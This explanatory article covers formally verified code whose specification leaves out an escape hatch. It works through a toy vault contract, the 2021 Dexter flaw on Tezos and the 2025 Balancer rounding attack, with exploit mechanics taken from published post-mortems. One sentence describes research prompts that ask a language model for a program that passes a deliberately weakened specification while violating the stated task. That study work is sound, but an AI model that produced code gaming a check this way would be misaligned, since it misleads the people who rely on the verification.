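# Formally verified code whose specification leaves out an escape hatch

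## What a proof about a program covers, and what it leaves unsaid

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program should do. Unlike a test, which tries one input at a time, a proof covers every input in its scope at once, so engineers have long used formal verification on hardware and software whose failure could kill or ruin people.

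Whoever writes a specification usually starts from a promise that a party has made to others, in ordinary language, about what its program will or will not do. Sometimes the specification leaves out an escape hatch, a path in the program or its setup that lets someone get out of what the party promised. The proof is then correct, but the promise can still fail. Documented cases come from smart contracts, electronic voting and cryptographic libraries, and most were accidents.

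### Contracts, specifications and provers

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves assets by its own rules. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no bank in the middle. The main platform is Ethereum, where developers write most contracts in Solidity. A compiler turns the Solidity into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network runs. An entry point is a function that outsiders can call, and a privileged function is an entry point that only an administrator, an owner or a governance vote may call. *Neuroforger* (2026), a paper on checking contracts with language models, gives three reasons why mistakes in contracts are expensive: nobody can patch the code after deployment, anybody can call it, and logic errors account for the vast majority of losses from real attacks.

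A common form of specification, proposed by Tony Hoare in 1969, consists of a precondition P, a piece of program C and a postcondition Q, written {P} C {Q}. It means that if C starts in a state where P is true, and if C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example, {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1} is true. Tripakis (2026) stresses in his lecture notes, *Formal Specification, Verification, and Synthesis*, that the precondition is an assumption and the postcondition is a guarantee.

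An invariant is a statement about a program's state that must hold before and after every call. Proving one takes two steps. The first is to show that the invariant is true after the constructor, which sets up the contract when it is created, has run. The second is to show, for each entry point, that a call that starts with the invariant true also ends with it true. By induction, no sequence of calls can break the invariant.

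*The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of tool for producing these proofs. In both, the user writes the statement to be proved. A proof assistant checks a proof that the user also writes, while an automatic prover tries to find a proof itself. Lean and Rocq, which was called Coq before version 9.0 (Rocq Prover, 2025), are proof assistants. Writing a proof can take a lot of work. In a class exercise that Tripakis describes, a 12-line sorting program needed 10 to 18 lines of specification and about 600 lines of proof.

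Certora's prover is probably the best-known automatic prover in smart contract audits. The *Rules* page of Certora's documentation explains how it works. The user writes a rule with `require` lines (assumptions) and `assert` lines (guarantees). The prover translates the contract's code and the rule into one logical formula that is true for exactly those cases that meet all the assumptions and break a guarantee. A program called an SMT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds any, the user gets them as a counterexample. If none exist, the rule holds.

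With either kind of tool, the statement to prove comes from outside.

### A vault with three entry points

Suppose Alice sets up a contract for Bob with 100 coins in it and promises him, "The coins stay in the vault until day 30." Amounts are non-negative whole numbers with no upper limit. If the condition in a `require` line is false, the call fails and everything it did is undone.

```
contract Vault               // created on day 0, balance = 100, owner = Alice

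  deposit(n):                // anyone may call
      take n coins from the caller
      balance = balance + n

  withdraw(n):               // anyone may call
      require day >= 30
      require n <= balance
      balance = balance - n
      pay n coins to Bob

  migrate(target):           // owner only
      require caller == owner
      amount = balance
      balance = 0
      pay amount coins to target
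```

A function like `migrate` may have a legitimate purpose. If nobody can patch a deployed contract, an owner who finds a bug will want a way to move the money to a repaired one.

Specification A is "withdraw fails before day 30". As a Hoare triple:

{day < 30} withdraw(n) {the call has failed and the balance is unchanged}

The prover starts from an arbitrary day d, balance b, amount n and caller, and assumes only that d < 30. It then follows the code of `withdraw`, whose first line lets a call continue only if d ≥ 30. A counterexample would need a day that is both below 30 and at least 30. The solver finds no such number, so specification A holds for every amount, every balance and every caller, Alice included. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover `migrate` because the triple is about `withdraw`.

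Specification B is "no call lowers the balance before day 30":

{day < 30 and balance = b} f(…) {balance ≥ b}, for every entry point f

This turns one sentence into three proof tasks. For `deposit`, the balance ends at b + n, so a counterexample would need b + n < b, which is impossible because n is at least zero. For `withdraw`, the call fails before day 30, as in the proof of A, and the balance stays at b. For `migrate`, the only check is that the caller is the owner, and if it passes, the balance ends at 0. A counterexample therefore needs d < 30, caller = owner and 0 < b. The prover reports one in which Alice, the owner, calls `migrate` on day 10 and takes the balance from 100 to 0.

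So the same code passes A and fails B. `migrate` is the escape hatch, and Alice's call is its trigger, the condition or call that opens it. Certora's tool can run this kind of check directly, using what Certora calls a parametric rule, which leaves the method unspecified. The tool reports a separate result for each function of the contract and a counterexample for each function that breaks the rule.

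Alice can make B pass in several ways. She can delete `migrate` or add `require day >= 30` to it, and either change makes the promise true. She can also leave the contract alone and change the check. Certora's language has filters, which skip chosen functions, and "preserved" blocks, which add assumptions while the prover checks an invariant. If she skipped `migrate`, or assumed that the caller is never the owner, what still looks like specification B would pass. Certora's documentation warns that filters and added assumptions are unsound, meaning the prover can verify an invariant that the contract can violate. Filters have a legitimate use, which is to save computing time, but anyone who relies on the result has to read the filters and assumptions as well as the main property.

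### "If" and "only if"

Three statements about the vault look alike in English:

- If day 30 has come and the balance suffices, `withdraw` pays.
- `withdraw` pays only if day 30 has come.
- Coins leave the contract, by any entry point, only if day 30 has come.

The "if" statement describes the service the vault provides. It would stay true if Alice deleted the line `require day >= 30`, since a vault that pays out at any time also pays out after day 30. The "only if" statement about `withdraw` is specification A, which rules out early payment through that entry point. The "only if" statement about every entry point corresponds to specification B, and it is the only one of the three that rules out early payment through an entry point nobody listed.

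People tend to write the "if" kind of specification, because they build programs to do things and check whether those things happen. In *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts* (2016), Christian Reitwiessner of the Ethereum project told his audience that desired behaviour is easy to test but the absence of undesired behaviour is hard to check. Formal verification is good at checking for that absence, but only for the undesired behaviour that someone put into the specification.

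An invariant checked across all entry points can reveal a fault that a function-by-function specification would miss. In an early trial at Certora, described in *WIP: Finding Bugs Automatically in Smart Contracts with Parameterized Invariants*, Bernardi, Dor and colleagues (2020) checked a property called bounded supply, which requires that the number of tokens in existence never exceed a fixed limit. One target was an auction contract in a test release by MakerDAO, the organisation behind the digital currency Dai. The prover checked each public function and flagged `deal`, which closed an auction and created the prize in new tokens. In the paper's simplified version of the code, a new auction started with a prize of 2²⁵⁶ − 1 tokens, and bidders competed by accepting less. An attacker who could start an auction, bid 2²⁵⁶ − 100 and meet no competition for an hour would have collected that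 many tokens. Auditors and bug hunters had also found the fault independently. A specification written function by function, with "closes the auction and pays the winner" as the entry for `deal`, would have described the faulty behaviour as correct.

Specification B also has a gap, because a vault that never pays anyone satisfies it. Bob presumably wants his coins on day 30, so the full promise includes the "if" as well as the "only if". The "if" can be awkward to state. *KindHML* (2026), which presents a new logic for contracts, claims that the Certora Prover and other existing tools cannot express liquidity properties (roughly, that users can get their money out). If that is right, even a careful author may be unable to write part of an ordinary promise in the specification language.

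### Why the prover cannot find the missing line

The formula that goes to the solver is built from the code and the specification, and Alice's sentence to Bob is in neither. If the specification omits a requirement, no assignment of values in the formula can violate it, so the solver cannot find a violation of that requirement.

An omission from the specification makes a proof easier. By two rules that Tripakis gives, if {P} C {Q} is true, it stays true when a weaker statement replaces Q or a stronger one replaces P. Dropping a guarantee weakens Q and adding an assumption strengthens P, so neither can invalidate a proof, and an author who forgets something gets no error message. In the sorting exercise, the likely slip is to require that the output be in order but forget that it must also be a rearrangement of the input, in which case a program that always returns an empty list counts as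 correct.

If a specification assumes too much, its assumptions can never all be true at once. The proof is then vacuous, which means it succeeds whatever the program does and gives no information about it. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives a simple example, a rule that assumes both x > 2 and x < 1. No x satisfies both, so no counterexample exists and the rule passes for any contract. Real cases are harder to spot. Another rule on that page deposits money, transfers it, and then asserts that the recipient's balance has gone up. The deposit fails unless the caller attaches a payment, the transfer fails if the caller attaches one, and the rule uses the same payment setting for both calls, so no run reaches the assertion. By default, according to Certora's *Vacuity*, the prover marks such rules as verified, though a simple option tests for them. That option would not have helped Bob, because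 Specification A is too narrow rather than vacuous. Days before day 30 exist, and the proof does establish something about them.

*Formal verification of smart contracts*, the guide on ethereum.org, explains that violations go undetected when the specification is poor, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the contract has no bugs. Researchers have started to search for such gaps. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) includes prompts that ask a language model for a program that passes a deliberately weakened specification but violates the task as described in plain language. The prompt has to include that description because the prover alone could not show that the program violates the task.

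### Promise, specification, proved code, running code

In the vault example, the code stayed the same while the specification changed. In practice, the promise, the specification, the verified code, and the code that runs can all differ, and a difference between any two of them can allow an escape hatch.

A small wallet contract shows all four. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, worked on SimpleMultiSig, an Ethereum wallet that makes a payment or other call when enough of its owners have signed. He began with nine properties in ordinary English. The last, "The program has no other functionality", is an "only if" condition that rules out any behavior the other eight don't describe.

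The formal specification had seven rules, and the prover confirmed them all, taking between about two and 49 minutes for each. All seven concern one function, `execute`. One gives the conditions under which `execute` succeeds, and the others give conditions under which it fails. No rule corresponds to "no other functionality". The omission does no harm here, because the only other function in the wallet's code, apart from the getters that Solidity adds for reading public variables, has an empty body and accepts incoming money. But if the contract had contained a `migrate` function, none of the seven rules would have been about it. Bugrara called the specification partial and listed what it left for later, including the constructor's set-up of the wallet, changes in the wallet's balance, and re-entrancy, where an outside program calls back into a contract before the contract has finished its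 work.

The proved code was also a different program from the original. Bugrara required exactly three signatures, where the original accepts any threshold set at creation, and he used a newer version of the compiler. The older version had added a hidden copying loop to the bytecode, and provers generally need human help with loops. The proof also assumed that one input was shorter than 2¹⁶ bytes. These simplifications were sensible and he documented them, but they mean that someone who ran the original wallet and cited the proof would be citing a proof about a similar program.

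Other projects have had gaps of each kind. Runtime Verification's *How Formal Verification of Smart Contracts Works* describes one between promise and specification. When the firm formalised the ERC20 token standard, it found that the informal text left some cases open. Bernardi and colleagues thought that stating the properties was the hardest part of the process, harder than proving them.

A proof is supposed to guarantee that the code meets its specification. Filters, extra assumptions, vacuous rules and bugs in the prover can undermine that guarantee. Provers are large programs, and *Neuroforger* notes that they have given wrong verdicts, both for and against a property, even on fairly simple contracts.

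The code covered by a proof is often a simplified version of the code that runs. *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026) argues that much academic work proves results about idealised models, and that these results do not carry over to production contracts. Compilation can also introduce differences. The project behind *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) compared specifications with compiled contracts before starting its proofs. In most of the specification errors it found, the specification made a check earlier than the bytecode does. Some contracts accepted inputs that the specification rejected. For the vault, the crudest mismatch of this kind would occur if Alice proved B about a vault without `migrate` and then deployed the one printed above.

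The verification boundary separates proved code from code that users trust without proof. Other people's contracts usually lie outside it. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (2021) points out that contracts often call unverified and possibly hostile outside code, which limits what a proof can safely assume.

### Mistake, purpose and open statement

Alice may have made the omission by mistake, adding `migrate` late, for emergencies, and never going back to the specification. Or she may have made it deliberately, having seen that B would fail, and published the proof of A because "formally verified" would reassure Bob. The code, specification and proof are identical in both cases, so evidence of which one happened has to come from elsewhere, such as what Alice wrote to colleagues or what she did on day 10.

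Alice could also have told Bob, "The coins stay in the vault until day 30, unless I move them to a new version." The code still has the escape hatch, but she breaks no promise by using it, and Bob can decide whether he trusts her enough. Bugrara's list of unproved properties discloses the limits of a specification in the same way. Some arrangements fall between an open escape hatch and a hidden one. Bernardi and colleagues tested 24 types of token for bounded supply, and eight failed. Six of those failed because the limit on creating new tokens rested on assumptions outside the blockchain, so someone could create more but was not supposed to. Whether that counts as disclosed depends on whether the holders knew.

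Protection against deliberate omissions starts with who writes the theorem statement. The Lean reference manual describes a procedure for checking a "seriously malicious proof" in high-risk settings, such as marketplaces where people buy proofs. The person who wants the assurance writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a tool named comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. If Bob writes specification B himself, Alice cannot answer with a proof of A. The manual adds that the check is meaningful only if the trusted statement is correct, so it doesn't help Bob if he forgets to ask about `migrate`. Mutation tests, which put deliberate faults into the code to see whether the proof then fails, partly address this problem. If Alice offers her proof as a commitment, which limits her later choices so that Bob can rely on them, he needs to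 know which entry points it covers before he acts on it.

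## Dexter, 2021: a proof that matched a flawed specification

Dexter was an exchange on the Tezos blockchain where people swapped tez, the chain's own currency, for other tokens without a company in the middle. Its developer, camlCase, released it on 30 September 2020 after an audit, testing and formal verification. In February 2021 Nomadic Labs, the firm that produced the proof, announced a flaw that let outsiders take funds from Dexter without permission. The proof was correct, but the specification had left out a case. Everything Nomadic Labs published about the flaw indicates that the omission was accidental.

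### The pool and its price formula

Each Dexter contract held a pool of tez and one kind of token. Liquidity providers deposited some of each in return for a share of the pool, and traders bought from the pool and sold to it. A separate contract, written to a Tezos standard called FA1.2, recorded who owned the tokens, so Dexter had to call that contract to move any.

A formula set the price. Leaving fees aside, every trade had to keep the product of the two holdings constant. Suppose the pool holds X tez and T tokens, and a trader sells it t tokens. The pool then has T + t tokens, so its tez must fall to XT/(T + t), and the trader receives the difference:

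payout = X − XT/(T + t) = Xt/(T + t)

With 100 tez and 100 tokens in the pool, 10 tokens sell for about 9.1 tez and 100 tokens for 50, before fees. Dexter charged a fee of 0.3%. With the fee, selling t tokens into a pool of T tokens and X tez returns 997tX/(1000T + 997t) tez (Milo, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022, *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework*).

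### The audit, the tests and the proof

Trail of Bits' *Dexter* (2020), a four-week security review, lists 14 findings, five of them high-severity. The first was that someone could drain Dexter's assets by abusing the `updateTokenPool` entry point. The second was that `tokenToXtz`, the entry point for selling tokens (XTZ is the currency code for tez), wrongly sent the tokens to the user. The auditors caught that mistake in June 2020, but another flaw, in where the same entry point took tokens from, came to light eight months later.

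camlCase also ran property-based tests, in which a program generates large numbers of random inputs and checks a stated property on each.

The proof used Mi-Cho-Coq, a library that defines Michelson, the low-level language that Tezos runs, inside the proof assistant Coq. Given a program and a postcondition, Mi-Cho-Coq calculates the weakest precondition, the least that must be true at the start for the postcondition to be true at the end. For the program x := x + 1 and the postcondition x = 1, the weakest precondition is x = 0. The verifier then works on that logical statement and can ignore the details of how the program runs.

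Nomadic Labs' *Dexter* (2020) presented the result that October. The team had proved that the Michelson contract met a functional specification, which defines, for each input, what the contract stores afterwards and which operations it emits. The operations are a list of payments and calls that the blockchain carries out after the contract finishes. Of the 2,983 lines of Coq, 775 were specification, 1,936 were proofs, and the rest imported the contract.

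Nomadic Labs also tried to keep the jobs separate. One person worked on the specification with camlCase, camlCase wrote the code, and two verifiers did the proof. If the verifiers found that the code and specification disagreed, they had to go back to the other teams instead of changing one to fit the other. But time ran short, so the specifier helped verify three of the 11 entry points.

This process found that the code lacked some input checks that the informal specification required. It also found that some entry points accepted an order arriving exactly on its deadline, when they should have rejected it, and that `tokenToXtz` emitted its two transfers in the wrong order. The released version fixed all of these errors.

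### What Nomadic Labs said it had not proved

The same announcement listed three things that only the audit and the tests had covered:

- The soundness of the specification, meaning that it respects common-sense economic properties, for example that an attacker can't remove a liquidity provider's funds without permission.
- Communication between contracts.
- Properties over time, for example that a user who adds liquidity can always remove it later.

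The second gap came from the tool, Mi-Cho-Coq, which executed one contract call and then stopped. Proofs could therefore cover the operations that the call emitted, but not what happened when those operations ran. Nomadic Labs used `tokenToXtz` as its example. It could prove that Dexter emitted the request for the seller's tokens, but it could not even state in Mi-Cho-Coq that Dexter received them.

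Earlier versions of Dexter also had faults in this area. Trail of Bits had found exploits that involved calls between contracts, and Nomadic Labs acknowledged that Mi-Cho-Coq could not have detected them. Milo and colleagues later reproduced a bug that let a trader earn more by splitting a sale in two. At that time, Tezos ran both trades before it carried out the transfers from either. The contract kept its own running count of tokens but not of tez, so it priced the second trade with an outdated tez figure. In their counterexample, selling 14 tokens and then another 16 brought 5 tez each time, while selling all 30 at once would have brought 9. This bug is unrelated to the flaw of February 2021, and camlCase fixed it before deployment.

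### Selling Dexter its own tokens

A call to `tokenToXtz` had five fields: a deadline, the minimum number of tez the seller would accept, the number of tokens for sale, the address to receive the proceeds (`to`), and the token owner's address (`owner`). Dexter calculated the payout and emitted two operations, one to pay the tez to `to` and one to call the token contract to move the tokens from `owner` to Dexter. If either operation failed, the whole trade failed.

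Under FA1.2, a transfer is valid if the contract requesting it owns the tokens or has an allowance from their owner. An honest seller therefore gave Dexter a temporary allowance before the sale.

Nothing required `owner` to be the caller. Nomadic Labs' *A technical description of the Dexter flaw* (2021) describes two resulting escape hatches. In the smaller one, a thief could name as `owner` anyone with an open allowance to Dexter, sell that person's tokens and collect the tez. Users could have prevented this by resetting their allowances to zero after each trade, but several liquidity providers had left small allowances open.

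The larger problem was that the caller could name Dexter itself as the owner of the tokens. The transfer request then came from the tokens' actual owner, so the token contract accepted it and moved them from Dexter back to Dexter. Self-transfers are normal on Tezos, and the newer FA2 token standard requires token contracts to allow them.

With the same pool of 100 tez and 100 tokens and no fee, a caller who "sells" Dexter's own 100 tokens to Dexter receives 100 − (100 × 100)/200 = 50 tez.

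| | Before | After an honest sale of 100 tokens | After a "sale" of Dexter's own 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tez in the pool | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Tokens in the pool | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Product of the two | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| What the caller gave up | – | 100 tokens | nothing |

With the 0.3% fee, the payout is about 49.9 tez, in line with the "roughly half" that Nomadic Labs reported. A provider who owned a tenth of this pool would have gone from 10 tez and 10 tokens to 5 tez and 10 tokens. Anyone could trigger this loss with a single call, which made Dexter worse in this respect than the vault example, where only Alice could call `migrate`.

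### Why the proof still went through

Simplified and without the fee, the specification of a successful `tokenToXtz` call looks like this:

{the deadline has not passed and Xt/(T + t) is at least the minimum} tokenToXtz {Dexter has emitted a payment of Xt/(T + t) tez to `to` and a request to move t tokens from `owner` to Dexter}

If `owner` is Dexter's address, the code still emits the payment and a request to move t tokens from Dexter to Dexter. These operations satisfy the postcondition, which concerns what Dexter emits.

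The specification omitted the requirement that a sale succeed only if `owner` is the caller. Nomadic Labs later concluded that the caller's own address was the only safe value for the field, which made the field unnecessary.

In its October announcement, Nomadic Labs described the transfer in `tokenToXtz` as going "from the caller to Dexter". A contract that matched this description would have prevented the self-sale, since Dexter was not the caller. The deployed code accepted any owner, and because the proof went through, the formal specification presumably allowed this too. Someone who read only the announcement would have misunderstood what the team had proved.

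Keeping the teams separate didn't help here, because it catches disagreements between the code and the specification, and the two agreed. In *dexter spec*, Jakobsson, Sojakova and González based the formal specification on the informal one, which Nomadic Labs had prepared with camlCase. If nobody thought of a case while preparing the informal specification, it was unlikely to come up later.

When it announced the flaw, Nomadic Labs placed it under the first of its three exclusions, the soundness of the specification. It quoted its own October warning about attackers who remove other people's funds and added that the words had "proven prophetic". That classification is right, but the second exclusion mattered too. The statement that Mi-Cho-Coq could not express, that Dexter ends up with the tokens someone sold to it, is false for a self-sale. If the verifiers had been able to write it down,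 their proof would have failed in exactly this case. The third exclusion had little to do with it. One call was enough, and a provider could still withdraw afterwards, only with fewer tez. (A missing property about many steps in a row is what caught out Balancer, another exchange, in 2025.)

Formal verification still has no general method for closing the first gap. In *Correct and Computable Specifications in Lean*, Sorensen (2026) lists exploits of contracts that behaved as written but had poor specifications, and calls the problem largely open.

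### How the funds came back

Nomadic Labs found the flaw in Dexter by chance while preparing a Tezos upgrade that would change the order in which the blockchain carries out calls. It was reviewing contracts that the change might affect, but the flaw was unrelated to the upgrade. Nomadic Labs told camlCase and delayed a public statement until discussing the flaw could no longer harm Dexter's users.

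In the meantime, a "White Knight" operation used the bug to withdraw the funds from the contract and return them to their owners. Nomadic Labs' *Dexter Flaw Discovered; Funds are Safe* (20 February 2021) passes on a report that the operation had finished and all funds were safe. Nomadic Labs did not say how much money was involved or who carried out the withdrawal.

### Dexter 2

By the time of the announcement, a team led by Nomadic Labs had rewritten the contract to remove the bug and was working on a proof that bugs of this class could not recur. The team promised to publish the new specification with the code and asked the community to check whether it included the right safety properties.

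The new contract, Dexter 2, went through several rounds of verification. Runtime Verification's *Dexter 2’s Formal Verification* (2021) describes a proof in two layers. Engineers first proved invariants on paper, assuming that every entry point works as specified. They then used the K-Michelson prover to check that assumption against the bytecode. The main result was that the price of a share in the pool, measured in tez and tokens, never decreases. The first proof had lacked this sort of economic property. A self-sale would violate it by taking tez out of the pool without putting tokens in.

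That result has two weak points. It rests on a paper argument that only people checked, and that argument depends on outside contracts. Runtime Verification told users to make sure that the token contracts they deal with behave correctly and cannot be upgraded.

Nomadic Labs did similar work on a contract closely related to Dexter 2, for a Tezos feature called liquidity baking, which adds newly created tez to a shared pool in every block. Its *Progress report on the verification of Liquidity Baking smart contracts* (2021) says that Dexter's specification was flawed and describes proofs of higher-level properties meant to avoid a repeat. The central property is that XT/L² never decreases, where X and T are the amounts of tez and tokens in the pool and L is the number of liquidity tokens, which represent shares in the pool. Dividing by L² keeps honest withdrawals from lowering the value. If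 the owners of half of 100 shares withdraw from a pool of 100 tez and 100 tokens, XT falls from 10,000 to 2,500, but XT/L² stays at 1.

This invariant alone would probably have missed the original flaw, because X and T are read from the contract's own storage. A contract that adds t to its token count at every sale would record 200 tokens after the self-sale in the table, while the token contract's ledger would show 100. The recorded product would be 50 × 200 = 10,000, so the invariant would hold.

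Seeing the problem requires comparing the contract's count with the token contract's ledger. Nomadic Labs did state a property relating the two, but Mi-Cho-Coq still could not handle calls between contracts, so the team tested the property on random sequences of calls. It also tested for what it called a global gain, where an attacker ends up with more of some asset and no less of any other. It generated 100 starting states, ran 100 calls from each, and found no global gain. A self-sale is a global gain, so this test could have exposed the flaw in the old contract if the random generator had at some point put Dexter's address in the `owner` field. According to Nomadic Labs' *Follow-up on the verification of Liquidity Baking smart contracts* (2021), the tests concentrated on the assumptions behind the proofs, which is a sensible choice.

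### Proofs across several contracts

In *Formalising Decentralised Exchanges in Coq*, Nielsen, Annenkov and Spitters (2022) went further and proved invariants that link one contract's data to another's. They used ConCert, a Coq framework that models the blockchain itself, including calls between contracts.

In Dexter 2 the main contract keeps a count of liquidity tokens, while a separate contract issues them and keeps its own total. If the two figures drift apart, the exchange pays people the wrong amounts. The proof that they agree has three steps:

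1. The main contract's count equals its starting value, plus the tokens it has ordered the other contract to create, minus those it has ordered it to destroy.
2. The issuing contract's total equals its starting value, plus and minus the orders it has received.
3. The orders that one contract has received from another are the same as the orders the other has sent. Nielsen and colleagues proved this once for any pair of contracts.

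The two figures therefore agree if they started out equal, someone paired the contracts correctly at setup, and no calls between them are pending. A second theorem shows that the contract's record of its tez matches its real balance once no transfers are pending.

While formalising the contracts, Nielsen and colleagues also found flaws in Dexter 2's informal specification that would have led to vulnerabilities like those in the first Dexter. The code didn't have these flaws, and the developers confirmed that the specification was wrong. So an expert team that knew about the accident of February 2021 had still written a specification with similar flaws. Nielsen and colleagues recommend writing a specification and its formalisation together.

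They did not verify the contract for the traded token, because Dexter 2 has to work with many different ones. As a result, neither theorem compares the recorded number of traded tokens with the token contract's ledger, and a self-sale makes those two figures differ. Both theorems would hold in the self-sale above, because the record of 50 tez would match the real balance and the number of liquidity tokens would not change. The rewritten entry point and the proof that the code follows the corrected specification protect Dexter 2 from the self-sale instead.

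The proof still assumes that the traded token's contract follows the FA1.2 standard. Nomadic Labs (2021) formalised that standard in Coq and verified three token contracts against it. For any other token, the assumption needs separate evidence.

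## Balancer, 2025: solvency was proved, but not what repeated swaps could do

Balancer is an exchange where traders swap tokens against pools that other users have filled. On 3 November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error to drain pools in Balancer v2, its second version. Certora had formally verified the contract behind most of these pools in 2022. As with Dexter, the proofs were correct but the specification was incomplete. Nothing published suggests that the omission was deliberate.

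### Pool tokens and the quantity D

In Balancer v2, one contract called the Vault holds every pool's tokens, and each pool has its own contract that calculates prices. The attacker mostly targeted Composable Stable Pools, which hold assets that should trade near one to one or at a known exchange rate. A typical pair is WETH, which is ether in token form, and wstETH, a staked-ether token worth somewhat more.

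People who supply assets to a pool receive pool tokens, which represent shares in it. To set prices, the contract calculates a number D, which BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) describes as the pool's virtual total value. Leaving fees aside, a swap should not change D, so when a trader asks for a certain output, the contract calculates the input that would keep D unchanged. Exchange developers call D "the invariant", although it is a number and not a statement about the contract's state. The price of a pool token is roughly D divided by the number of pool tokens, so if D falls and that number stays the same, the price falls.

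Two features of the design helped the attacker. Traders could swap pool tokens inside the pool like any other asset. They could also send the Vault a batch of swaps, and the Vault settled only the net amounts at the end. A trader could therefore sell pool tokens they didn't own, as long as they bought them back in the same batch.

### What Certora proved in 2022

Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) summarises work done between June and September of that year. It names ComposableStablePool among the contracts in scope and states that the code is correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora wrote. After the attack, Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) gave the two main properties:

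- The pool-token balances of all users never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can mint new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

These properties exclude some serious faults, such as a bug that lets someone create shares for nothing. Certora says they guaranteed solvency "at a high level", but neither sets a minimum for the pool's assets. Suppose a pool has 100 pool tokens and 100 ether, and its contract contains a function like Alice's `migrate` that sends all the ether to an outsider. Afterwards the users' balances still add up to 100 pool tokens and nobody has minted anything, so both properties hold even though the pool is empty. A swap that charges too little also removes assets without changing the number of pool tokens.

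### How a rounding error emptied the pools

Solidity does arithmetic in whole numbers, so contracts count tokens in tiny units, with 10¹⁸ units per token for the assets here. Before a swap, the pool's contract multiplied each amount by a scaling factor that included the exchange rate, then rounded down. It should have rounded up the output a trader requested. Because it didn't, it charged for slightly less than it handed over.

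Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, found a scaling factor of about 1.058132 in one of the attacker's transactions. The damage depends on the size of the swap:

| Units requested | After scaling | After rounding down | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.988 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.907 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,058,132,408.690 | 1,058,132,408 | less than one part in a billion |

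So the attacker first had to make the pool almost empty. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* follows one batch through a pool of wstETH and WETH:

1. The attacker sold about 6,826 borrowed pool tokens for 4,271 wstETH and 1,977 WETH. This left exactly 100 billion units of each asset in the pool, or one ten-millionth of a token.
2. The attacker then made small swaps in groups of three. In the first group, one swap reduced the pool to 5 units of wstETH, the next took out 4 of those, and the last reset the balances for another round. After 25 rounds the pool had 299 units of wstETH and about 6.6 billion of WETH.
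3. The attacker bought 6,846 pool tokens for 11 wstETH and 13 WETH, which repaid the loan with 20 to spare.

The attacker made about 4,260 wstETH and 1,964 WETH from this one batch. With wstETH counted at its scaling factor of 1.218, the attacker sold pool tokens for an average of 1.05 WETH each and bought them back for less than 0.004.

The swap of 4 units caused the damage. The contract scaled the balance of 5 to 6.09 and rounded it to 6, then scaled the requested 4 to 4.87 and rounded it to 4. It therefore set the price as if 2 scaled units would remain, when the one unit left was equal to only 1.218 scaled units. In pools like this, a token gets much more expensive as it runs out, so an 18% error in the requested amount became a much larger error in the price.

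### Counting the losses

Published totals for the losses range from over $100 million to about $130 million, mostly because they cover different things. On the day of the attack, Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) also cited an estimate of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* gives more than $100 million on nine blockchains, while Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, count $128.64 million on six.

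The "$120+ million" in Brener and colleagues and BlockSec's figure of over $125 million both include losses at forks, which are other exchanges that run copies of Balancer's code. CertiK lists the losses separately, with about $113 million at Balancer, $3.8 million at Beets and $12.4 million at Bex, and reduces the total to about $96.4 million after subtracting funds that were frozen or returned.

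AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that Balancer's post-mortem put the theft at $121.1 million, with $45.7 million "protected or recovered". The $45.7 million includes $19.3 million in pools that Balancer paused in time, which helps explain why The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* reports only about $28 million salvaged.

Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, closed about four months later, citing the attack. In September 2026, its former chief executive proposed winding down the exchange itself and distributing the remaining treasury, as The Block's *Balancer proposes winding down protocol and distributing treasury to BAL holders* (2026) reports.

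### Two properties that the old code would have failed

After the attack, Certora named two more properties that would have caught this kind of bug. The round-trip property is that swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the trader started with. The share-value property is that no user operation lowers the value of a pool token.

The formula for D is unwieldy, and the contract solves it by repeated approximation. Dexter's simpler rule, which keeps the product of the two holdings constant, is enough to show the effect. Suppose a pool charges no fee and holds 18 units of token A, with a scaling factor of 1.058132, and 100 units of token B, with a factor of 1. A trader buys 17 A and then sells them back.

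| | Requested output rounded down | Requested output rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| A in the pool, scaled | 19 | 19 |
| Product to preserve | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Requested A, scaled | 17 | 18 |
| A left, by the contract's calculation | 2 | 1 |
| B the pool must then hold | 950 | 1,900 |
| Trader pays for 17 A | 850 B | 1,800 B |
| Trader receives for returning 17 A | 897 B | 1,794 B |
| Trader's result | gains 47 B | loses 6 B |

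With rounding down, the trader gains 47 B without giving up any A, so the round-trip property fails. The pool goes from 18 A and 100 B to 18 A and 53 B, while the number of pool tokens stays the same. Each pool token is therefore worth less, so the share-value property fails too.

The real attack was a longer version of this. In CertiK's trace, the small swaps between wstETH and WETH lost the attacker a little money, and the profit came from selling pool tokens before those swaps and buying them back afterward. The share-value property describes that damage more directly, without requiring anyone to guess which sequence of swaps an attacker will choose. Runtime Verification had already proved a property of this kind for Dexter 2 in 2021.

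Rounding up fixes the example above, but Trail of Bits warns that the usual rule, "rounding must favor the protocol", can miss edge cases when a user combines several operations.

### Errors that simplified arithmetic hides

Adding the right property might not have been enough. Certora acknowledges that "abstracting" the functions of StableMath, the library that calculates D, simplified the proofs but could hide small rounding errors that build up. Abstracting a function means replacing it in the proof with a stand-in that has only some of its features. Provers often need this because multiplication and division of unknown numbers are hard for SMT solvers.

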